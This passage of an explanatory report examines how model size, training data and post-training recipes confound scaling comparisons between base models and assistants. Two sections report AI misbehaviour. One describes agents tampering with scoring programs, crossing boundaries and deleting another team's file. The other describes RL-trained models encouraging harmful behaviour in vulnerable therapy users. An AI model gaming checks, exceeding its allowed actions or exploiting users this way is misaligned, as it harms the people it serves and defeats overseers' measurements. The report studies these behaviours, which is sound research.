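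In their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

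Other training methods and tasks also avoid the crossover. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models trained with a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limits. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes within 512 attempts, while its trained version solved some. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. But longer training alone cannot be enough, since pass@256 kept falling in the longer runs of both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

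### Which crossovers are real

Many published crossovers may be noise. Researchers estimate pass@100 and pass@101 from the same samples, so if one estimate is off by chance, its neighbors are too, and the difference between the two models' curves can fall below zero over a long stretch. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) accepts a crossover only if a confidence band for the whole difference curve shows both a gain at some k and a loss at a larger one. It applies this test to nine public models at token limits (caps on the length of each answer) of about 3,000 to 16,000. Only one model passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of tests.

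The token limit can create or hide a crossover. DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 64 when answers could have 8,000 tokens. With 16,000, the curves crossed, but the later loss was too uncertain to pass Yang's test. With 32,000, it passed. The tight limit had cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and only 12% of DeepScaleR's, which hid the starting model's strength. (That starting model had already learned from another model's written reasoning, so this comparison isolates reinforcement learning and not post-training as a whole.)

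On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed clear crossovers and two with 7 billion did not. This is weak evidence that model size has an effect, because the four models also differed in their training.

Yang traces the real losses to a small minority of problems, about 2–3%, where the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. In a controlled comparison, four versions of a single base model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, all fell behind the base model at about k = 200 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning kept the model ahead at every k up to 4,096.

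Yang's results also include one training recipe, SimpleRL, at four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Gain from training at k = 1 | Gain from training at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +26.2 points | +38.1 points |
| 7 billion | +14.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 14 billion | +14.3 points | −1.7 points |
| 32 billion | +14.8 points | −2.1 points |

From 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, training helps at k = 1 and seems to hurt slightly at k = 128, although none of the losses is statistically significant after correction. D is almost the same in both cases, at +0.3 points for k = 1 and +0.4 for k = 128. The number of attempts therefore changes whether training appears to help, but hardly changes how the effect of training varies with model size.

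Adding the smallest model produces a large interaction, with D at −11.4 points for one attempt and −40.2 for 128 attempts. But the base version of that model failed to finish 78% of its answers within the token limit, compared with 1–2% for the larger base models. Much of the apparent effect of size probably comes from those unfinished answers.

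## How models in a released family differ besides size

Even with a fair test, the models may differ in more than size. Developers usually release models as a family, at several sizes under one name, but the data, the length of training and the post-training often change with size too. Any of these differences can change the shape of a scaling curve.

### Base models that are partly post-trained

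Many developers now add instruction data before post-training officially begins, so a model labeled "base" may already have learned much of how to act as an assistant.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The pretraining data includes instruction-following and SFT-style text, which makes up 159 gigabytes of the 21.6 terabytes of training data the team released. Mid-training adds more instruction data, along with records of AI agents carrying out tasks, written in the family's own chat template. A checkpoint from the end of mid-training has therefore already been trained on its chat template, whereas an older base model may not have been.

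Early instruction data moves part of the effect of post-training into the base scores. Suppose it adds 10 points to the score of a large base model, which can learn an answer format from little data, but only 2 points to the score of a small one. If each model's score after full post-training is the same with or without the early data, the measured gain from post-training falls by 10 points at the large size and 2 points at the small size, so D falls by 8 points.

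At least one company, Arcee AI, offers a checkpoint without such data. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before adding any instruction data or lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, developers typically introduce instruction data in later phases of pretraining.

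Comparing TrueBase with the finished base model, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, does not isolate the effect of instruction data. The finished model had 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, a lowered learning rate and extra training on long texts, so the two checkpoints differ in at least four ways. They also cover only one model size, which is not enough for a scaling curve. Arcee also released *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, an early checkpoint of a 26-billion-parameter relative, which had 8.8 trillion tokens and had already seen a lot of mathematics and code. Including it gives two sizes, but with different amounts of training.

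### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls it "training on the test task" when a developer uses knowledge of the tests to choose training data. Including instruction data in pretraining is one form of this. Developers can also do it without leaked test questions, for example by adding thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU, or by picking the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

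Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pretraining compute, about 6 × parameters × tokens. r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

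The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models gained much more than newer ones, often rising from chance level, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

This alone does not prove that test-task training caused the gap, since heavy fine-tuning might hide a real advantage. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only copies of the older models, the copies gained an advantage over the originals similar to that of the newer models, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. The researchers also tested ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored by option text, but a large one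 when the same questions had lettered options. If newer models had memorized the questions, they should have done better in both formats.

Fine-tuning also changed the shape of the base curve. Before fine-tuning, older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 10²² floating-point operations, the compute of Pythia 6.9B, and then improved sharply, a pattern researchers call emergence. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the compute of Pythia 410M, and a linear fit to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The sudden rise remained when the Brier score replaced accuracy, so accuracy's pass/fail threshold was not its main cause.

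*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) approached the same question by fine-tuning checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on several tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite it as further evidence that fine-tuning on a task moves emergence to smaller scales.

The correction helps predict assistants from base models because it measures what a base model can quickly learn to show. It is less suited to measuring the effect of post-training. Fine-tuning is itself post-training, so a corrected base score no longer describes a base model, and fine-tuning the assistants in the same way could erase part of the effect being studied. The correction also needs suitable data, which may not exist. For sycophancy, it is hard to say what neutral training data would look like, since training a model on how to respond to a user's opinion changes the tendency that the test measures.

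A later method does not need a large training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts each model with reinforcement learning, using one example from the benchmark and then the test questions themselves. The models' rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA differed in direct tests but were much more similar after this adaptation. This supports the idea that familiarity with the task had distorted the original rankings. However, the closer agreement does not prove that the new rankings are accurate, because practice on both benchmarks could also teach the models the same narrow skill.

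### Tokens per parameter

The ratio of training tokens to parameters usually falls as models get larger. A widely used estimate from 2022 puts the best ratio for a fixed compute budget at about 20. Developers go far beyond it for small models, because a small model is cheap to run and keeps improving with more text. These are the figures for K2-Horizon, with ratios calculated from the models' nominal sizes:

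| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 5.03 trillion | 5,600 |
| 3.7 billion | 22 trillion | 5,900 |
| 7 billion | 22 trillion | 3,100 |
| 32 billion | 22 trillion | 690 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 22 trillion | 610 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active) | 15.1 trillion | 40 |

Four of the models had the same data and recipe, which is unusually good for a released family. Even so, the 3.7-billion model had almost nine times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion one. This is unavoidable. If a developer gives every size the same text, the ratio changes, and if the ratio stays fixed, the amount of text changes. (For the largest model, the ratio is about 660 if one counts only active parameters, so its place on the curve depends on a choice about counting as well.)

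The ratio matters more if it affects base models and assistants differently, and there is evidence that long pretraining makes fine-tuning more damaging. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B on the same instruction data. The base checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

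To find the mechanism, they trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise harmed models more if they had trained longer. Early on, extra pretraining improved the model more than its growing sensitivity to noise harmed it. Later the harm was greater, so further pretraining made the model perform worse after noise was added. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

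*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of catastrophic overtraining to how developers end pretraining. Most lower the learning rate, which lets the model settle where the loss is "sharper", meaning that it rises more steeply when the parameters move. In the simplest theory, training at a learning rate η is stable only up to a sharpness of about 2/η, so halving the rate doubles the limit. Later fine-tuning then does more damage to the sharper model.

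The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining. Its forgetting after fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but they do not claim to have proved causation. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, yet the models trained on more tokens were more fragile. This suggests the number of tokens matters too, though a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

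*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on GSM8K, although it made small vision models more stable. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states its practical conclusion in its title. Its experiments include 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount.

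If the small models in a family have the most tokens per parameter, fine-tuning may degrade them more than the large ones, making D too high. For example, if the small assistant lost 3 points and the large one lost none, D would rise by 3 points. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, because nearly all the evidence on overtraining comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most of it from supervised fine-tuning. The learning-rate schedule can also differ within a family. In K2-Horizon, the 0.9-billion-parameter model's learning rate fell throughout pretraining, while the team held it constant for the other five models until mid-training.

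Plotting results against compute instead of parameters accounts for some of the difference in training length. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of compute. These two models almost coincide on a plot against compute, though they look like evidence that size hardly matters when plotted against parameters. Models trained with the same compute can still have different ratios of training tokens to parameters, so they may respond differently to fine-tuning.

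### Post-training that changes with size

Developers also change the post-training itself. The K2 Team writes that "we adjust the recipe to fit the capability of each model", and the stages in K2-Horizon differ considerably:

| Parameters | Main post-training stages |
|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | Alternating reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then two merged specialist models, then distillation in place of SFT |
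| 3.7 and 7 billion | Reinforcement learning of specialist models, then SFT on 250 billion tokens, then preference training to stop repetitive loops |
| 32 and 36 billion | SFT; the published timeline shows no reinforcement learning |
| 375 billion | Reinforcement learning of specialists in five domains, merged into one model, then SFT on 330 billion tokens |

Distillation trains a student model to imitate one or more teacher models. It can give a small model skills it would have been unlikely to find through its own trial and error. Alibaba distilled larger models into the smaller members of its Qwen3 family, so the models on a curve through all the Qwen3 assistants differ in the kind of post-training they received as well as in size.

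The invented scores below show how this can change a curve. In the second row, post-training adds 10 points at every size. In the third, distillation adds another 12 points for the small model and 10 for the medium one. In the last, only the large model gets an extra round of reinforcement learning, which adds 12 points.

| Models | Small | Medium | Large | D, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
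| Base | 30 | 45 | 60 | |
| Assistants, same recipe | 40 | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| Assistants, smaller two distilled | 52 | 65 | 70 | −12 |
| Assistants, extra training for the largest | 40 | 55 | 82 | +12 |

With distillation, the assistants gain 13 points from small to medium but only 5 from medium to large, so the benefits of scale seem to shrink. Extra training for the largest model makes those benefits seem to accelerate. Both bends in the curve come from differences in training rather than size.

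Arguably, size caused the change of recipe. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to the 0.9-billion model, the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with code. The small models also tended to fall into loops after long training on agent tasks, so the team added an extra stage for two of them. Using the same recipe at every size might have broken one of the assistants and made D very large.

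A comparison can reasonably measure either the effect of a fixed recipe at each size or the effect of the best recipe a developer can find for each size. The second is closer to what users get, but it depends on how much effort the developer put into each model. The K2-Horizon team released 380 checkpoints covering every training stage of all six models, so researchers can at least study the difference stage by stage. The 3.7-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models went through the same stages, which makes them the best-matched pair of assistants in the family, though two sizes cannot establish a trend.

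### Safety training that looks like an effect of size

A change in post-training can also make a disposition appear to depend on size. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) further trained 11 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that could reward bad behavior. In the Therapy Talk setting, the model counsels simulated users with problems such as substance abuse. Half of the users are vulnerable and like to be encouraged, even in behavior that harms them. Another language model plays the user, satisfied or dissatisfied, and supplies the reward.

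The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged harmful behavior in vulnerable users than in others. This gap tended to be smaller in larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between gap and size. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that larger models are inherently safer.

The researchers then applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Both developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no harmful exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training, not size, provides the protection. They reason that this kind of reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses a model already produces, and that safety training makes the harmful ones rare.

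The base models show that 7 billion parameters are not enough for protection. But chat training also protected the smallest chat models poorly. The benefit of safety training therefore seems to have depended on size, unless the larger models received better safety training. Distinguishing these explanations would require small base models and details of what each developer did at each size. The study has only two base models, both of the same size, so it cannot give a value for D.

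The trend also reversed in other settings. Larger chat models had bigger gaps when a general-purpose assistant gave advice about harmful actions (correlation +0.81) and when it discussed politics (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The correlation approached the protective one in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but also to be better at detecting and exploiting a user's desire for approval. The researchers did not test base models in these settings, so it is unknown whether safety training also explains these trends.

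### Too few models, however many questions

Statistical adjustment could separate the effect of size from those of tokens, data and post-training, but it needs many models in which these vary independently. Few families include matched base models and assistants at five or more sizes, and fewer still include the checkpoints between training stages. If the smallest model is also the only distilled one, as in K2-Horizon, no calculation on the final scores can separate the effect of size from that of distillation.

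Large benchmarks can hide this shortage. Suppose that the effect of post-training varies between model pairs with a standard deviation τ, and that chance differences on individual questions have a standard deviation s. With m pairs and n questions per pair, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(τ²/m + s²/(mn))

If τ is 10 points and s is 50 points, testing five pairs on 1,000 questions each gives a standard error of 4.5 points. With 100,000 questions each, it is still 4.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of models. Testing 20 pairs on 1,000 questions each would halve the standard error to 2.3 points. The sycophancy study by De Marez and colleagues had the same problem.

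Models from one family are not fully independent, since they share data, code and developers. Five sizes of Qwen give less information about models in general than five models from separate developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for this by treating each family as one group when they calculated statistical significance. Researchers can also train their own series of models and control everything except size, though usually at small scale.

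### Pooling families and looking at the upper range

The alternative is to pool many families and hope that their differences average out. Some evidence supports doing this after the fine-tuning correction. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 scored far higher than Llama 2 on MMLU and GSM8K, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After it, all three families followed very similar curves against compute. The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and by as many as 21, so pooling uncorrected base scores would mix the effect of scale with a considerable effect from training on the test task.

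Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, pooled on a much larger scale, with about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. They did not average the post-trained models, whose quality varies widely even when they share a base model. Instead they estimated the 98th percentile, a score that only 2% of tuned models with a given amount of pretraining compute should exceed. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

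q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition math problems.

Official base models were already close to this upper curve on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A base model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less, whereas the upper range of tuned models' scores rose much more steadily with compute. Zhang and colleagues infer that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training better than it predicts base scores.

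The finding is useful for planning, but part of the contrast comes from the method. The researchers compared individual base models with a summary of many tuned ones, and a summary is naturally smoother. They also required β to be zero or positive, so the fitted curve cannot fall even if larger models do worse, which makes it unsuitable for detecting inverse scaling.

An upper curve can also have a different slope from the average curve. Suppose that small tuned models average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and large ones average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 98th percentiles are about 61% and 70%. The average rises by 20 points but the 98th percentile by only about 10, because scores vary more among the small models, on which people have tried a wider variety of recipes. Subtracting the base slope from the upper slope would therefore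 not give D. Also, few groups can afford to tune the largest models, and with fewer than 50 tuned models at a given level of compute, the 98th percentile is little more than the best score obtained.

Zhang and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. The share of later models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. For a flat line that ignored compute, the average difference was 3.6 points, so this test is better evidence of the height of the upper range than of its slope.

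On four of the six benchmarks the curve stayed fairly stable over time, but on mathematics it kept changing. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the estimated upper score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The slope of a curve pooled over several years therefore depends on which sizes developers released most recently.

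## What closed models hide about size and training

All of these adjustments require facts that the developers of the leading assistants mostly keep secret. Outsiders can prompt the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but cannot download them, and usually do not know their size. Outsiders may therefore be unable to plot even one point on a scaling curve.

### What an outsider would need

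To compare base models with assistants, an outsider needs six things for every model on the curve:

| Needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | There is no base curve, and so no D |
| Number of parameters | The model has no place on a size axis |
| Pretraining compute | Longer training can look like greater size |
| Post-training stages | A change of recipe can look like an effect of size |
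| Token probabilities | Nobody can calculate likelihood scores or margins |
| A fixed version | Nobody can repeat the test on the same model |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest survey of what companies disclose, scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40, though part of the drop may be due to the criteria and companies added in 2025. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Most large developers ranked in the middle, and the index team suspects that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be very open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what went into their models.

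The index is a year old. It covers OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the index is only indirect evidence of what these companies disclose about their current models.

Google has released base versions of its open-weight Gemma models, but public base models from the closed families are rare and old. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes the model as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, with knowledge up to September 2021. It can't serve as a baseline for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in late 2026. Its size is also unclear. The name suggests that it is the same size as its predecessor, the 175-billion-parameter davinci, but Microsoft's *Davinci-002* catalog entry describes it as smaller and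 faster. Its sycophancy score therefore can't be plotted at a definite model size.

Token probabilities are often missing too, which is why the cybersecurity study described earlier could not score GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 by likelihood. Closed developers sometimes provide fixed versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, but may later withdraw them. Microsoft lists curie and davinci as deprecated, so outsiders may no longer be able to repeat the sycophancy re-test on the same models.

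### A wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

When developers do not describe their post-training, observers guess, and others may accept those guesses as fact. In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus described strange behavior in text-davinci-002, one of the post-trained models in the sycophancy re-test. Asked "are bugs real?", it almost always replied that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. When janus rewrote part of a reply, the model often returned to the same final sentence.

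The post called this narrowing "mode collapse", and its original title attributed it to RLHF. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. The post is now called *Mysteries of mode collapse* and opens with a correction. In it, janus recalls discussing the behavior with dozens of people over several months, none of whom objected to the explanation.

OpenAI later published an index of its models but has since withdrawn it. A Chinese copy survives on cfanz.cn. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters scored 7 out of 7.

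The index also shows that davinci was the wrong baseline for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on both text and code. Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci therefore mixes the effect of post-training with that of a new base model. Janus also reported on code-davinci-002 in a few tests. In one, which asked for random numbers from a simulated Python program, code-davinci-002's numbers were the most evenly spread of the three models', and text-davinci-002 did better than davinci.

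The correction does not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. OpenAI collected highly rated outputs from all of its models, so if some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits through supervised fine-tuning. However, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-002's outputs narrowed more than those of RLHF models, and that some RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. Settling the question would require knowing which models wrote the fine-tuning examples.

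The index also affects the rough estimate of D for sycophancy in OpenAI's models. The estimate assumed that text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001 were both FeedME models, and the index lists them that way. But OpenAI warned in the index that models trained by the same method might have had different data.

### The hindsight neglect plot

A better-known curve has a similar problem. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler et al., 2023) includes a plot in which GPT-4 reverses a case of inverse scaling, but the report does not disclose the model's size, training compute or training method.

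The task, called hindsight neglect, was one of the winners of the inverse scaling contest. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he should not take it, but he does and gets lucky, earning $5. The prompt first shows ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model that learns from them to judge bets by their outcomes will wrongly answer that David was right to take the bet.

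The plot has five models in a row: ada, babbage, curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy falls among the earlier models, then rises sharply for GPT-4. A reader could easily take this for a single scaling curve that turns upward at the end. But the models may differ in post-training as well as size:

| Model in the plot | Post-trained? |
|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie | No, if the names mean what they meant in OpenAI's API |
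| GPT-3.5 | Unclear, because the name covered one base model and three post-trained ones |
| GPT-4 | Unclear |

The GPT-4 report specifies whether the base or the RLHF version produced its exam and benchmark results, but not which one produced the result in this plot. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know either. If it was the RLHF version, the jump could come from scale, post-training or both. Even if all five models were base models, scale would not be the only difference, because the GPT-3.5 base model was trained on a different mix of data from the GPT-3 models. The plot therefore shows that a version of GPT-4 did well despite the misleading examples, but not that scale was the reason.

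Better evidence that scale can reverse the trend comes from Google's PaLM base models. Wei and colleagues report these results on the same task:

| PaLM parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

These models belong to one family and had no post-training, so a reversal can occur without post-training, though post-training may still contribute to one. McKenzie and colleagues found some signs of a U-shape in OpenAI's FeedME models, but also in OPT, a family of base models. The trend kept falling in the DeepMind and Anthropic models.

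McKenzie and colleagues also received results on five tasks for two versions of GPT-4, one of them labeled as an early RLHF model. Both were nearly perfect on a logic task and on a set of simple algebra questions with misleading examples. If the other version was a base model, as the labels suggest, then GPT-4 could do well on these two tasks without RLHF. They had no compute figure for GPT-4, so they put its scores in the margin to the right of their plots. This is more cautious than joining the points with a line, which would imply a known difference in compute between GPT-4 and the other models.

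### Two Gemini models in December 2026

The same ambiguity affects current safety tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using.

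Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan's estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the 54.8-point gap between the two Gemini models is far too large to be chance.

Google has usually used the name "Flash" for its faster and cheaper models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash may be smaller than Neon. But it also belongs to an earlier generation with a different recipe. Separating the two effects would require training a model of Flash's size with Neon's recipe. If that model cheated in 12% of runs, the recipe would account for 50.8 points of the gap and size for 4. If it cheated in 60%, the recipe would account for 2.8 points and size for 52. The published scores fit both cases equally well. Even this experiment would give only one possible division of the gap, because the recipe could have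 a different effect at Neon's size.

The other scores are weak evidence that the training recipe matters. Google's Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those models vary widely in size, size probably does not explain most of the gap. The rate also fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic might have changed the model's size as well as its training. Whatever the cause, the scores are useful to a customer choosing between these products, but much less useful for predicting how the next, larger model will behave.

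### Substitutes for size

Researchers who do not know a model's size can plot its behavior against a general index of capability, as Merrill and colleagues did for forecasting. This puts models from every developer on one axis. But post-training also raises capability scores, so the index does not isolate the effect of scale.

Suppose a small and a large model have the same post-training and both cheat in 20% of runs. The small model scores 40 on a capability index and the large one scores 60. Extra reinforcement learning then raises the large model's score to 80 and its cheating rate to 50%. An outsider who sees only the small model and the retrained large one will find that cheating rises by 30 points as the index score doubles. The whole increase came from the extra training, not from size.

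Outsiders can also vary how long some closed models reason before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine tasks from the inverse scaling contest. Accuracy mostly rose or stayed flat as the models reasoned longer, even though larger models had done worse on these tasks in the contest. More reasoning and more pretraining can evidently have different effects, so their scaling curves are poor substitutes for each other.

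A third option is to study open-weight models and assume that closed ones behave similarly. Researchers can run proper experiments when the developer has also released the base checkpoints. However, the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, while the six best closed models cheated in 4.1% or less, so post-training may have had quite different effects in the two groups. The sycophancy results also differed between the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a trend in one family may not hold in another. Open models are better for showing that an effect can occur than for estimating its size in GPT-6.2 Astra.

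### Regulators and embedded assessors

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document parameter counts and training compute, and to give these figures to the authorities on request. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so the figures do not automatically reach researchers. Even with the figures, researchers could only place an assistant on the horizontal axis of a scaling curve. They would still not know the base model's score or how the same post-training would have affected a model of another size.

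Embedded assessors might supply both. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each of which works within an agreed scope. Neither arrangement guarantees that assessors can test base models or checkpoints from between training stages. To estimate D, they would need such checkpoints at two or more model sizes, and permission to publish the comparison.

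A developer could also run base and post-trained models of several sizes under a public protocol, then publish the scores and the ratios between the sizes without releasing any weights. Outsiders could then calculate the slopes, though they would have to trust the figures unless an assessor checked them. So far, such information has mostly come out informally. The sycophancy score for GPT-4's base version appeared in a comment on a forum post, and McKenzie and colleagues received their GPT-4 results in private correspondence, with no further details about either model.

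## Experiments that train and post-train every size alike

Researchers who train their own models do not depend on what developers disclose. They can give every size the same data and post-training, keep every checkpoint, and choose the tests in advance. This design measures D more cleanly than any other, but it is expensive, so the models are small.

### The design

A good version of the experiment has four steps:

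1. Train at least five sizes of one architecture on the same text.
2. Save each finished base model, then put copies of it through the same post-training with several random seeds.
3. Test the base and post-trained models on the same questions, under both scoring rules and with both kinds of prompt.
4. Calculate D separately under each protocol.

Each base model also needs a complete training run, including the final lowering of the learning rate. Using early checkpoints from one long run takes less compute but can be misleading. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one from a complete run of 40 billion tokens and one a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens in a longer run. Their base scores were almost the same, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After the same fine-tuning, and with 16 attempts at each problem, the model from the complete run solved 18.0% of the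 easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

Even this design cannot hold everything fixed, because the ratio of tokens to parameters still changes with size.

### EvoLM

EvoLM, a suite of more than 100 models, mainly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, comes close to this design. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then continued pretraining most of them on 50 billion tokens, mainly of mathematical text, followed by SFT on 100,000 mathematics problems and reinforcement learning on other problems, which rewarded correct final answers.

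The table shows five of the models. The base score is the average on six commonsense and science tests before continued pretraining. The other scores are averages on two mathematics tests, with one answer per problem and no random sampling.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Base score | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 51.9 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
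| 4 billion | 80 billion | 50.2 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 52.3 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 55.3 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |
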